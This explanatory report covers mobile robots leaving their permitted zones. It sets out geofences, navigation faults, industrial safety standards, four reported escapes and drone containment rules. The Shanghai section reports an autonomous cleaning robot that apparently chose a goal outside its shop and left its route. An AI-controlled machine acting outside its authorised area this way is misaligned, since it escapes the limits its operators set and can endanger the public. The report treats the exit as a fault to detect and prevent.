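# Robots that leave their enclosure: gates, privileges, cameras and the detection of unauthorised exits

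## What counts as a robot leaving its enclosure?

An autonomous mobile robot travels and works without a person steering it. Mines run haul trucks this way, warehouses run driverless forklifts, and several companies send small delivery robots along city pavements. Most of these robots are allowed to move only within a set area, called the enclosure, which is bounded by a fence, a line on a digital map, or both.

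An invented example helps define the other terms. A wheeled inspection robot patrols a fenced yard at an industrial site, photographing gauges and checking for leaks. The yard has one gate. Twice a day the robot drives through it by itself, inspects a row of storage tanks on the other side and comes back. A public road lies beyond the tanks.

The chain-link around the yard is a physical fence, which blocks the robot's path. The robot also has a virtual fence, or geofence, a software boundary that it compares with its estimated position so that it can stop before crossing. The two fences need not follow the same line. The virtual fence may run a metre inside the chain-link, and it has to shift at the gate when the robot has permission to pass, or the robot would stop in front of an open gate.

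The operating zone is the area in which the robot currently has authority to move by itself. Mining has a formal version, the "autonomous operating zone". The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines in New South Wales, takes its definition from ISO 17757, the international safety standard for driverless earth-moving and mining machines. Those machines are much heavier than an inspection robot, but according to the scope statement in *Earth moving machinery and mining autonomous and semi autonomous machine system safety*, from the British standards body BSI, many of the provisions can apply to other autonomous machines on worksites. The operating zone can change while the enclosure, the yard, stays the same. While the robot is out at the tanks, its operating zone covers the yard, the gateway and the tank area. Once it is back, the zone shrinks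 to the yard.

A privilege widens the zone. It is a permission for a particular robot to do something under stated conditions, such as pass a certain gate in daylight when nobody is working at the tanks. A second robot of the same model in the same yard may have no such privilege. This arrangement is ordinary for outdoor machines. *Safety risk sources of autonomous mobile machines*, by Malm, Tiusanen and colleagues, describes machines in ports, mines and factory yards that drive by themselves up to an access border and need permission to go further.

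An excursion is any movement outside the operating zone, whether or not harm follows. A robot that rolls two metres through a gate someone left open and then returns has made an excursion. So has one that drives around the tanks after its privilege has run out, even if it passed the gate properly. BSI uses the same word in the scope of a farm machinery standard, which covers systems that prevent "unintended excursions" past a physical or virtual boundary. A containment failure is an excursion that the controls were meant to prevent but did not. Nearly every excursion in the yard will be a containment failure. An exception would be a technician steering the robot by handset to a van on the road without telling anyone, because the fence was not meant to stop technicians.

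Neither definition requires harm, and at least one mine regulator has taken a similar line. In *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum lists a breach of the designated area caused by a system malfunction as a reportable incident, in the same table as collisions. A truck that fails to start on the control room's command is not reportable.

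### Authorised, noticed, unnoticed

A news report of an escaped robot can describe three different events. In an authorised exit, the inspection robot uses its privilege to pass the gate, and no excursion has taken place. In a noticed unauthorised exit, the robot leaves without permission, but an alarm sounds or a guard notices, so someone can respond. In an unnoticed unauthorised exit, the robot is outside while everyone on site acts as if it were still in the yard.

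An authorised exit can still cause problems. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a cluster of robots from the delivery company Coco that blocked a pavement one Monday morning. Coco said a deployment error made several robots reroute at once as they left their station to start the day. The robots were meant to be outside and the fault was in their routing, so a better gate would not have prevented the blockage.

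The same story shows why "noticed" needs a careful definition. A woman out on a run filmed the robots, so in the everyday sense somebody noticed them straight away. For safety, the news must reach a person or system able to act on it. A passer-by who films the inspection robot on the road has not helped much until the control room hears of it.

The unnoticed exit matters most because nearly every response, such as sending a stop command, warning drivers on the road or walking out to fetch the robot, depends on someone knowing that it has left. Meanwhile the robot keeps moving. Malm and colleagues give 1.2 metres per second as the typical top speed for indoor driverless trucks in restricted areas. At that speed a robot covers 72 metres in a minute and 720 in ten. Some robots already on the streets are faster. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports a top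 speed of 13 miles per hour on roads and bike lanes, or about 3.5 kilometres in ten minutes.

Taking people off the machine also removes the most obvious way to notice a problem. The NSW Resources Regulator warns that a mine without operators on the spot loses their sight, hearing, touch and smell, so problems take longer to identify and may lead to a more serious incident. Malm and colleagues point out that with nobody at the scene, it is harder to limit the damage or prevent a second accident, and the machine itself may be unable to detect a fire or even a major collision.

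The fault that lets a robot out can also hide the exit. Suppose the inspection robot's position estimate is five metres off, and the robot crosses the virtual fence. The fence does not trigger, because the estimated position is still inside it. The control room's screen uses the same estimate, so it shows the robot in the yard, and the log records nothing unusual. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several controls at once. It is the main reason to have at least one boundary check that does not depend on the robot's own navigation.

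For a given machine in a given place, an exit that nobody knows about leaves the site unable to respond, and probably without a record from which to count such exits later. Some noticed exits are still worse than some unnoticed ones. A haul truck that leaves its road in full view of the control room can kill someone within seconds, while a small robot may sit undetected against a kerb all night.

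### How a robot moves without a driver

How a robot drives helps explain how it can be wrong about where it is. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook from a Stanford course, describes driving as a loop of seeing, thinking and acting. Sensors collect raw data, software uses the data to estimate the robot's position and surroundings, other software decides what to do, and motors carry it out. The result changes what the sensors pick up next, and the loop starts again. In *EasyNav*, an open-source navigation system that Martín Rico, Moreno and colleagues (2026) ran on real robots indoors and outdoors, separate modules handle the sensors, the map, the position estimate, the planner and the motor commands.

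The position estimate usually starts from odometry, which counts wheel turns and adds up the distance. Small errors accumulate, so if the inspection robot's odometry is off by one centimetre in every metre, its estimate is three metres out after a 300-metre patrol. *A comparative study on the accuracy & repeatability of mobile robotic platforms* (2026) explains that measurements that don't depend on counting wheel turns limit this drift. The robot may recognise fixed markers, or it may use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map from sensor data while locating the robot on it.

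The map records where the robot can drive and what it must avoid. The planner typically works out a route in two stages, with a global plan from start to goal and a local plan that adjusts as people, vehicles and other obstacles appear. *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a real robot similar to the yard example. Its global planner divides the site into a grid, gives each cell a penalty, and uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the path with the lowest total penalty. A controller converts the plan into speed commands, and a feedback module triggers a new plan when something unexpected blocks the way.

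These parts run at different rates. In Gammelli and colleagues' example of a quadrotor drone, a three-dimensional map updates about twice a second, the planner runs about ten times a second and the flight controller about two hundred, so at any moment the drone acts on information of mixed age. A wheeled robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a map that updates at the same rate as the drone's, could travel 60 centimetres before a closing gate appeared on the map. To deal with this, Martín Rico and colleagues label every piece of data with the time it refers to, and they warn that systems that ignore those times make systematic geometric errors.

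A fault in any of these parts can take a robot out of its zone. An error in the position estimate shifts the virtual fence relative to the ground. An out-of-date map has the same effect even when the position is correct, and Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum lists failure to update survey plans as one of the human errors that can lead autonomous equipment into unauthorised areas. The planner can choose a route that should not have been available to it. Even when the position, map and plan are all correct, the robot can skid or its steering can fail. In these last two cases, unlike the others, the control room has a fair chance of seeing the exit happen, because the robot's position estimate may well remain accurate.

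### Where the remote operator fits in

A remote operator is a person who watches or steers robots from elsewhere, usually several at a time. The clearest terms for this work come from research on road vehicles. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote driving, where the person controls the vehicle's motion, from remote assistance, where the person provides information or authorisation and the vehicle keeps driving itself. Both build on remote monitoring, which means watching and assessing the data.

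Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* reports that companies such as Coco once relied on remote human drivers for the whole trip, but that almost every company now lets its pavement robots navigate, with supervisors stepping in only when necessary. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the definition of remote assistance from J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, under which help arrives when the automated system "encounters a situation it cannot manage". If a robot leaves its permitted area because its position estimate is wrong, its software detects no such situation. It sends no request, and the operator, who may have a dozen other machines on the screen, has no prompt to look. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an experiment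 on people supervising remote robots, found a need both for robots that ask for help and for people who can step in unasked.

The European Union's machinery regulation, available on EUR-Lex, defines the supervision of autonomous mobile machinery as remote and "non permanent". The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see, directly or indirectly, where it is moving and working. The system must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, and the machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. Because nobody has to watch at every moment, the supervisor relies heavily on the alert to learn of danger.

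### Sensors, separation and operators

Different industries developed their own safety standards for these machines, and the standards take different approaches to keeping people safe. Tiusanen, Malm and Ronkainen (2020), in *An overview of current safety requirements for autonomous machines*, reviewed the international standards for mining, farming, industrial trucks, cranes, railways and several other fields, and found three safety concepts.

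In one concept, sensors on the machine detect people and obstacles, and the machine slows or stops so that humans and robots can share a floor. Tiusanen and colleagues restrict this to indoor use, because the available sensors were fit only for that. They worry about how sensors fail. A failing sensor does not detect a person, and in fog or dust its performance deteriorates gradually, with no clear point at which it stops being good enough. Malm and colleagues report that in 2019 no sensor certified to the level normally required for protecting people had a range of more than four metres. Sensors have presumably improved since, but even a perfect person detector would not keep a robot in its enclosure. The inspection robot could roll through the gate and along an empty road without meeting anything that would make it stop.

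Another concept is separation, in which the site isolates the autonomous machines and controls who and what may enter their area. This suits busy outdoor work such as mining. In the ISO 17757 model, people and crewed vehicles may work inside the zone if the system can track them, for instance by electronic tags. Sites commonly use interlocks, which stop a machine when its gate is opened or keep the gate shut depending on the machine's state. Much of this equipment is meant to keep people out. Keeping robots in is a related but separate task, so the NSW Resources Regulator lists controls on leaving the zone separately from controls on entering it.

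The remaining concept relies on an operator. The machine may have some sensing, but when a problem arises it stops and hands control to a person nearby or at a distance. Tiusanen and colleagues think this is suitable where little is going on, hazards are unlikely and there is enough time to alert the operator. The yard at night might meet the first two conditions, but the third is harder to meet. If the road is 30 metres beyond the gate, a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second reaches it in 25 seconds, and in that time the operator has to see the alert, understand it and act.

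Handing over or stopping also requires a safe state, the condition a machine should fall back to when something goes wrong, often stopped with its brakes on. Tiusanen and colleagues point out that a worksite machine can halt, whereas a road vehicle has to stay controllable long enough to get out of the traffic. The inspection robot's safe state is to halt, which is not safe in a traffic lane.

Real sites mix the three concepts. Malm and colleagues describe outdoor systems that combine fences, gates, access control, messages from a central fleet controller and sensors on the machines. In one example, adapted from an international technical report, a machine serves three closed areas. In two of them it moves slowly enough to stop within the four-metre range of its best-certified sensor. In the third, where the safety function is needed less often, it drives faster and relies on a pair of longer-range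 sensors with a lower rating. The EU machinery regulation also allows such mixtures. It requires an enclosed zone with perimeter protection, or devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both where the risk assessment requires it.

When layers of protection are mixed, one failure need not lead to danger, since another layer may catch it. But each layer can also fail in new ways, and Malm and colleagues list seventeen groups of risk sources connected with control and safety systems alone. Whether the layers back each other up depends on how they fit together at a particular site. The standards were weak on this in 2020, when Tiusanen and colleagues found them written mainly for manufacturers, with little on the responsibilities of whoever runs the worksite. That has begun to change for industrial mobile robots. According to *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic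 Systems Deployment* (2025), the American standard R15.08 has one part for the manufacturer, one for the integrator who installs the system and one for the end user. This division matters for the yard because the robot's manufacturer may never have seen the fence or the gate.

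## What has happened when robots got out?

In the example yard, a gate, a virtual fence and a remote operator back each other up. The real robots in the best-known escape stories had far fewer safeguards, as far as anyone has reported. They were a service robot on a test site in Russia, a lawn mower on a Californian campus, a vacuum cleaner in a Finnish home and a cleaning robot in a Shanghai shop. All four are small wheeled machines, far lighter than a mine truck, and no account mentions an injury. The evidence comes from journalists, owners and manufacturers, several of whom had a commercial interest.

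### Perm, 2016: an open gate

Promobot is a Russian company that makes service robots. In June 2016 its engineers were testing whether one could move around on its own at their site in Perm, a city near the Urals. A gate separated the site from the street.

The company described the escape in a blog post, which Laughing Squid quotes in translation. An engineer on the way to work opened the gates and forgot to close them. The robot detected no obstacle and left. It travelled about 50 metres to the road, where its battery ran out. The company noticed it was missing after about 40 minutes.

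New East Digital Archive reports that the robot stood in the street for 40 minutes, while NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, reports that it blocked traffic for about an hour before the battery died. According to BGR's *That Runaway Russian Robot Was Probably A PR Stunt*, the robots in the company's earlier videos moved at about one mile an hour. At that speed, 50 metres takes less than two minutes. If the company's account is right, the robot stood still in the road for nearly all of the 40 minutes, which agrees with New East Digital Archive's report but not with NDTV's.

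Many people saw the robot in that time. Promobot's co-founder, Oleg Kivokurtsev, told Digital Trends (*Russian robot escapes from lab, disrupts traffic, causes chaos in the streets*) that there was a small traffic jam and that one person called the police. NDTV describes a video in which a policeman guards the robot while cars swerve around it. The public noticed the robot almost at once, but the people who could have fetched it took 40 minutes to learn that it was out, even though it was 50 metres from their gate.

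All of this assumes that the robot got out by itself, which many people doubted at the time. BGR made the fullest case for a publicity stunt. It noted that the robot's screen was lit in the photographs although its battery had supposedly run out, and that the alley on its route had kerbs an inch or two high, whereas earlier videos showed the model only on very smooth floors. Someone had also removed the data recording when and with what camera the photographs were taken, although pictures in the company's older posts still had it. BGR could find the video only on Promobot's own account, and the company's blog post ended by mentioning a possible appearance that September at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference. Business Insider was also suspicious of the promotion, because the post opened with a reminder of upcoming product presentations.

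The lit screen has an innocent explanation if the drive motors cut out before the electronics, as they may when a machine's battery is low. Messaging apps often strip data from photographs, so bystanders' pictures could easily arrive without it. NDTV reports that a witness posted the video. The plug for the conference suggests a motive, but the company would probably have added it even if the escape was real. The kerbs are harder to explain. BGR concedes that none of this proves the escape was staged.

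About a week later, the same robot reportedly tried to leave again after engineers had reprogrammed it, according to Live Science's *Artificially Intelligent Russian Robot Makes a Run for It … Again*. In a statement reproduced by New East Digital Archive, Kivokurtsev said that the company had rewritten the robot's memory twice and that it still kept moving towards the exit. This does not fit well with the original explanation. If the cause was an open gate, the remedy was to shut the gate, and rewriting the memory would not have helped. Promobot was in the news again, with Kivokurtsev again speaking for the company, when one of its robots was wrecked in Las Vegas just before the CES technology fair, as Dezeen's *Robot run over by self-driving Tesla on way to CES* reports.

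The images are decent evidence that a Promobot stood in a street with a police officer beside it. The explanation of how it got there relies on the word of a company that gained a lot of attention from the story. The case can illustrate what an open gate might do, but it isn't a confirmed containment failure.

### Davis, 2018: a missing mower

The University of California, Davis, had a Honda Miimo, a battery-powered robotic mower, on trial from the manufacturer to cut a small lawn outside Voorhies Hall. Mowers of this type usually turn back when they sense a wire around the edge of the grass. The California Aggie's *Robotic lawn mower that cuts grass, greenhouse gas emissions misplaced* (2019) mentions both an electric wire and a perimeter that staff program for a specific area.

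The mower disappeared after about two months of use, during which its only trouble was an occasional shutdown when it got dirty. It was last seen on 8 November 2018, in the dock where it spent the night. It was still missing when the newspaper ran its story on 21 January 2019, more than ten weeks later. The newspaper did not report who first noticed the disappearance, or how soon.

The grounds supervisor, Matt Forrest, thought the machine was either misplaced or stolen, and nobody quoted in the article suggests that it drove away. Forrest added that stealing it would be pointless because a new owner would need the dock to program it, but a thief might not have known that.

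Theft still seems the most likely explanation. A mower that crossed its wire would have run down its battery and stopped on or near the campus, where someone would probably have noticed a white plastic machine on a lawn within ten weeks. The sighting in the dock doesn't rule out an escape, though. Tyson Mantor, the grounds superintendent, told the newspaper that the mower works around the clock, so it could have set off again after it was last seen.

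If the mower drove over the wire, this was a containment failure. If someone carried it off, the wire did not fail, because a boundary wire does nothing to stop a person from taking the mower. A position log would probably have shown which happened, because a mower under its own power leaves a slow, continuous track, unlike one carried in a van. The article mentions no tracking, and Forrest had not expected security to be much of a concern.

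### Pori, 2026: a vacuum cleaner and an open door

In October 2026 the Finnish newspaper Satakunnan Kansa reported that a robot vacuum had left a family's home in Pori, on the west coast. The technology site dawn.fi retold the story and tried to explain it in *Tämän vuoksi robotti-imuri onnistui karkaamaan omistajaltaan Porissa*. The family had recently acquired the robot. It left in the evening while the owner was out running with the dogs, and a search did not find it. How long it had been gone before anyone noticed is not reported.

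The rest is dawn.fi's inference, which the site calls very likely. From the newspaper's photograph, it identified the machine as an old, discontinued Roomba, probably the 620, nearly identical to a model it had reviewed seven years earlier. Such a robot has no laser scanner and keeps no map. It drives straight until it bumps into something, turns by a more or less random angle, and drives straight again. When the battery falls below a set level, usually about 30 per cent, it listens for a radio signal from its charging dock and follows the signal home.

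According to dawn.fi's reconstruction, somebody had left an outside door open. The robot hit a wall or a chair, and its next random heading pointed through the doorway. Outdoors it continued in a straight line until something made it turn again. By the time the battery ran low, it was out of range of the dock and had no signal to follow back.

This is plausible even without unusually bad luck. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 200 chance of heading out through the door after any one bump. After 300 bumps, the chance that it has left at least once is about 78 per cent. (These numbers are invented, and a doorstep would lower the chances.) The robot is much less likely to come back, because outdoors it may travel a long way between bumps and has to hit the same narrow opening from the other side.

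Only the walls and doors of the house confined the vacuum, and its designers presumably relied on somebody keeping the doors shut. It also had no way to detect that it was outside. A robot with a map might register that it had left the mapped area, and according to dawn.fi, modern vacuums draw such maps as they go. The site reviews vacuums and ends by recommending its buying guide, which is a reason for a little caution about the contrast between old and new models.

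### Shanghai, 2026: the cleaner that left its shift

AGIBOT, a Chinese manufacturer, ran the best-documented of the four trials of a robot's ability to stay put, though the company did not intend it as one. It put six of its G2 robots, humanoids on a wheeled base, to work in a convenience store in Shanghai's Xuhui district. The store stayed open to customers, and the company streamed everything live from 10:00 on 2 November 2026 to 10:00 the next day.

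Each robot had one job: greeting customers, fetching and packing goods, making coffee, serving hot food, restocking shelves or cleaning. 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the stream, lists four shifts: a lunch rush, an evening rush, a night shift from 22:00 to 06:55 without a human manager in the shop, and a breakfast rush. The robots passed or failed on their time on duty, the number of services they delivered, how they coped across the four shifts, and customer ratings. Staying inside the shop was not a separate criterion.

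By the end, the six robots had completed 1,730 tasks: 683 greetings, 369 items fetched, 277 shelf checks, 147 coffees, 128 table cleanings and 126 servings of hot food. 孙 and 游 (2026), in *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, attribute these figures to the company's own count. Four robots passed. The shelf robot failed for lack of initiative, and the cleaning robot failed partly because it had left the building.

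The account closest to the company's is *6 台智元机器人直播在便利店 24 小时打工，4 台成功“转正”*, published by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. During the night shift, the cleaning robot came to a full rubbish bin, left its set route and ran out of the shop. AGIBOT judged that the robot was not stable enough in the job and that its job rules needed re-tuning. The article does not report how long the robot was outside, how far it went, who noticed or how it came back.

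The story changed as it was retold. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) stays close to the Chinese text. NDTV (2026) adds that the bin was on the robot's route and that the robot failed to return. Antena 3's *6 roboți au fost puși să lucreze non-stop, 24 de ore* (2026), a Romanian report that names Interesting Engineering, TechSpot and IT之家 as its sources, says the full bin blocked the planned route. Neither the blockage nor the failure to return appears in IT之家's version.

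Two weeks after the trial, 茶饮消息's *第一批打工的人形机器人，有的已经失业了* (2026) gave a different reason. The bin was full, so the robot left the shop to look for another one. The same article lists two further mistakes by the cleaner, which scrubbed at the wood grain of a table as if it were a coffee stain and nearly threw away a customer's food. (新智元 reports that it did throw food away.)

The two explanations imply different faults. If the bin blocked the way, the exit was a navigation problem, in which the planner found a detour through the door. If the robot was looking for another bin, navigation may have worked perfectly, and the fault was in the software that decides what to do next, which had chosen a goal outside the shop.

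The search for a bin looks more likely. On the first day of the stream, a 紫牛新闻 reporter watched testers stand in the aisle and put a box in the way, and the robots stopped and went round (*会吐槽“工作好难”还会调侃回应刁难，被全网围观的便利店“硅基打工人”咋样了？*, 2026). They could handle an ordinary obstacle, at least while people were watching. 新智元 also describes the control software, Genie Master, as working out why a task has failed and changing its approach without waiting for a person. A cleaning robot that finds the bin full might therefore go further afield to find another unless something forbids it, and no account mentions a virtual fence at the shop door. This is a guess, which AGIBOT could confirm or refute from its logs.

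Full bins are common in a convenience store, but Ren Guanghui, a vice-president at AGIBOT's research centre, told reporters that robots working unattended still have to overcome rare exceptions, according to 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026). His examples of early faults were failed orders, order records that did not update and robots getting in each other's way. They did not include the exit. 新智元's long write-up also omits it, although that article appeared on the day the trial ended and reports the final score.

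TechSpot points out that nobody has disclosed whether the robots had charging breaks, maintenance or human help. *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére*, on the Hungarian science site Qubit, describes the event mainly as good advertising and notes that the number of people behind it is also undisclosed. Someone may well have followed the robot out within seconds, or it may have stood on the pavement until morning.

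### What the four cases have in common

| | Perm, 2016 | Davis, 2018 | Pori, 2026 | Shanghai, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Promobot service robot | Honda Miimo mower | Robot vacuum, probably an old Roomba | AGIBOT G2 cleaning robot |
| Boundary | Test site with a gate | Wire and programmed perimeter | Walls and doors of the home | Shop and a set route |
| What failed | Engineer left the gate open, according to the company | Unknown; theft possible | Open door, by dawn.fi's inference | Robot left its route after finding a full bin; how it passed the door is not reported |
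| Who noticed | Passers-by and police, later the company | Not reported | Not reported; the family searched | Not reported |
| Time until noticed | About 40 minutes for the company | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| How it ended | Battery ran out about 50 metres away | Still missing after ten weeks | Not found | Return not reported; robot failed the trial |

The most obvious cause these escapes share is an open way out. The company gave this explanation for the escape in Perm, and dawn.fi gave it for the one in Pori. The Shanghai robot must have gone through a door that was open or that opened for it. A robot that only avoids obstacles treats an open doorway as free floor. Closing the way out would have been enough in each case, but shops have to let customers in, and people forget to close gates.

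An obstacle on the route is a weaker explanation. In the Shanghai case, the obstacle appears only in retellings. In Pori, a collision may have turned the vacuum towards the door, but robots of that kind normally steer by bumping into things. In both cases, the robot may have been interrupted and then chosen a new direction without any check on whether it led outside.

The evidence on tracking is firmer because it comes from how the cases ended. Nobody could find the mower or the vacuum. In Perm, it took 40 minutes for anyone to notice that a robot was missing, although it was standing 50 metres away. Any position data these machines had did not reach anyone in time to be useful. A tracker would not have guaranteed recovery, since most stop transmitting when the battery runs out and a thief can remove one, but it would have left a last known position. There is no information about tracking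 in the Shanghai case.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

The rate of exits can't be calculated from news reports, because they give neither a full count of exits nor a measure of exposure, such as the number of hours that robots worked. Four stories would represent 400 exits if one exit in a hundred reached the press, but 40,000 if one in ten thousand did. Nobody knows the proportion, and it surely differs between a vacuum cleaner and a humanoid robot on a live stream.

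The exits that become news are not a representative sample. Dawn.fi introduced the Pori case as the week's funny story about robot vacuums. The Perm case involved a traffic jam, a policeman and a company eager to talk, and the Shanghai case had an audience of more than two million. Reporters have also covered robots that drove into police scenes and closed streets, and robots that staff could not switch off. Exits that nobody notices go unreported. A robot that rolls out of a warehouse at night and is back within five minutes gets no article either, and its owner has little reason to publicise the exit.

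The number of articles doesn't add much weight either. The Romanian report on the Shanghai trial comes at the end of a chain of four outlets that begins with AGIBOT. BGR found a similar pattern for Perm, where every English-language report it could trace drew on either Promobot's own post or one news agency's write-up.

Sales figures are a poor substitute for the missing exposure data. According to 茶饮消息, AGIBOT shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026 and built its 20,000th in September. The same article cites Counterpoint Research's finding that more than 60 per cent of the humanoid robots shipped in that half-year went to entertainment, education and data collection. Many of those robots may never have worked unattended near an open door, so one publicised exit among 20,000 robots is weak evidence that exits are rare. Success rates don't help much either. Eight G2 robots in a Nanchang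 electronics factory reportedly completed 64,828 operations in six days with 99.97 per cent success. That leaves about 19 failures, but the rate doesn't separate dropped parts from robots that left their stations.

The Shanghai trial comes closest to a measurement because its duration is public. Six robots running for 24 hours makes 144 robot-hours, with one known exit. The standard 95 per cent interval for one event in that time runs from about one exit every 26 robot-hours to one every 5,700. Even that range overstates how much the trial shows, because charging breaks would reduce the hours and the trial is discussed here because a robot got out.

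Press reports probably misrepresent the causes of escapes as well as their number. A journalist or an owner can see an open gate but not an error in a robot's position estimate. None of the four accounts gives a position error, an out-of-date map or a badly placed virtual fence as the cause, but this doesn't mean such faults are rare.

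## How often do autonomous machines leave their zone?

Exit rates have to come from rules and operating records, because press stories can't be used to calculate them. Public sources offer both an assumed rate and a measured one only for drones. Aviation regulators have written the assumed rate into their rules, and a trade association and a manufacturer have published measured figures. There is little comparable data for ground robots. The most useful record covers driverless haul trucks at one Australian mine, and the rate has to be calculated from it.

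The drone rules come from the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. European law has a "specific" category for drone flights that are too risky for the lightly regulated "open" category but don't need the full certification of an airliner. An operator who wants a permit in that category can work through SORA's ten steps and submit the result to the national aviation authority. JARUS (2024), an international group of aviation regulators, released version 2.5 in May 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a European edition in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), and the UK has its own version. The European edition aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, a level the regulators took from crewed aviation.

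### The zones around a flight

SORA divides the space around a flight into nested areas. The drone normally stays in the "flight geography", the space where the operator plans to fly. The contingency volume surrounds it and should be wide enough to allow for navigation and piloting errors. A drone that enters the contingency volume is in an abnormal situation, and the crew has to bring it back or land it safely. The two areas together make up the operational volume, which corresponds to a ground robot's operating zone.

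A strip of land called the ground risk buffer surrounds the operational volume. If the drone leaves the volume, its flight should end before it passes the buffer's outer edge. The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer, and a drone might come down there after a flyaway. The number of people in the adjacent area affects how strict the containment has to be for the permit. EASA warns operators not to add airspace they don't intend to use just to change which land counts as adjacent.

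In the example yard, the patrol route would be the flight geography, and the strip between the route and the virtual fence would be the contingency volume. The ground between the virtual fence and the public road would be the buffer, and the road would be the adjacent area. The comparison is imperfect because the inspection robot can stop and stay in the buffer, whereas a drone has to come down.

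SORA treats any exit from the operational volume as a loss of control, which JARUS defines partly as a situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence". A crash inside the volume is also a loss of control, so the rate of loss of control differs from the rate of exits. According to Traficom, the Finnish regulator, a flyaway happens when the operator loses control, the drone does not crash inside the volume or the buffer, the containment measures fail, and the drone flies on.

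Traficom also explains the source of the first number in this chain, the rate of losing control. SORA gives each operation an assurance level from I to VI, and each level sets a maximum rate. At level II, loss of control must occur less than once in 100 flight hours, and at level VI less than once in a million. These are limits that an operator has to meet, not rates measured from drone flights.

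### The four containment criteria

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *COR* sets out four containment criteria, which an operator has to meet at a low, medium or high level of robustness. Robustness depends on how well a measure works and how strong the proof is that it works, and the weaker of the two decides the level.

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the operational volume | No probable single failure leads to an exit, or fewer than 1 exit per 1,000 flight hours | Same as low | No remote single failure leads to an exit, or fewer than 1 exit per 10,000 flight hours |
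| Ending the flight after an exit | The crew or a device ends the flight at once; the operator tests the procedures | Same duty, with proof from flight tests or validated simulation | Same as medium, with continuing CAA oversight |
| Size of the ground risk buffer | At least as wide as the volume is high, unless the operator can justify less | Also allows for single failures, weather, the drone's performance and its behaviour when a containment device triggers | Same as medium, with continuing CAA oversight |
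| Staying in the buffer | No requirement | No single failure leads beyond the buffer; software and electronics that could cause this meet an accepted standard | Same as medium, with continuing CAA oversight |

The CAA defines a "probable" failure as one that is expected to happen at least once in a drone's working life. A "remote" failure is unlikely in the life of one drone but is expected to happen several times across all drones of that type. Because the criterion on staying in the volume contains an "or", an operator can satisfy it with an engineering argument about single failures and never measure an exit rate.

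Only that criterion contains a probability. The criterion on staying in the buffer calls for a design in which no single fault can take the drone out of it, and the CAA lists four ways to achieve this: an independent flight termination system, a second independent flight control system for emergencies, a tether, or a monitoring system that triggers safely when something critical such as navigation fails. Three of these are equipment that still works when the drone's main system is wrong, which is the remedy for a common-cause failure, and the tether does the same job mechanically.

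Under the buffer rule, a drone cleared to fly up to 60 metres high needs a buffer at least 60 metres wide. The CAA allows a narrower buffer for a drone with rotors if a calculation of how it would fall supports one, and may require a wider one for a drone with fixed wings or a parachute, since either can drift a long way.

The level depends mainly on the drone's size and speed, its assurance level and the people living around the site. EASA also considers any outdoor gathering within a kilometre of the operational volume. Drones below 250 grams always get the low level.

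One exit every 1,000 hours would be a lot for a machine that runs continuously. If the inspection robot patrolled around the clock, it would work 8,760 hours a year and leave the yard about nine times. Most drones fly far fewer hours, which may be why the rate seems stricter to drone operators than it would to someone running a warehouse.

### From an exit to a flyaway

Franken, Metz and Zuidhof (2025), in *Probability of a UAS Flyaway*, set out the sum behind the low level, which they take from JARUS's explanatory note. The drone leaves its operational volume once in 1,000 flight hours. The flight termination system, which forces the drone down, fails one time in ten. Multiplying the two gives the rate of flyaways:

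10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, or one flyaway in 10,000 hours.

A fleet that flew 100,000 hours would therefore have 100 exits, and in ten of them the drone would fly past the buffer. To stay under one death per million hours, no more than about one in a hundred flyaways could kill someone on the ground. That is plausible over farmland but much less so next to a packed stadium, which is a reason to require stronger containment where more people live or gather.

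The multiplication is valid only if one in ten is the failure rate during actual exits. A termination system might fail one time in ten on a test bench and more often in the field, because whatever pushed the drone out may also disable the system. Suppose that in a fifth of exits the cause is a position error that the termination system shares, so that it never triggers. It then fails in that fifth and in a tenth of the rest, which makes 28 per cent, and the flyaway rate rises from one in 10,000 hours to almost three. (The fifth is an invented figure.)

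A better termination system would lower the flyaway rate. EASA explains in its *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document* that it designed one of its approved methods to credit the system with a failure probability of one in a hundred. EASA states that probability per flight hour, so it can't be used directly in the JARUS calculation. If it held for each exit, the flyaway rate would fall to one in 100,000 hours.

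### The Dutch operators' count

Franken, Metz and Zuidhof wrote for DCRO, the Dutch trade association for professional drone operators, which thought the assumed rates were too high and set out to show it. DCRO says it had already used its members' statistics to persuade Dutch regulators, who feared flyaways, to cut the minimum distance between drones and major highways from 150 metres to 25 metres in 2016.

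For the 2025 paper, 37 member companies and four large foreign operators sent in their records, some going back to 2011. Together they reported 1,411,183 flight hours and one flyaway. Franken and colleagues give the probability of a flyaway as 1.4 per million hours, but one flyaway in 1.41 million hours is 0.7 per million. They appear to have copied the number of hours, in millions, in place of the rate. The mistake works against the association by overstating the rate.

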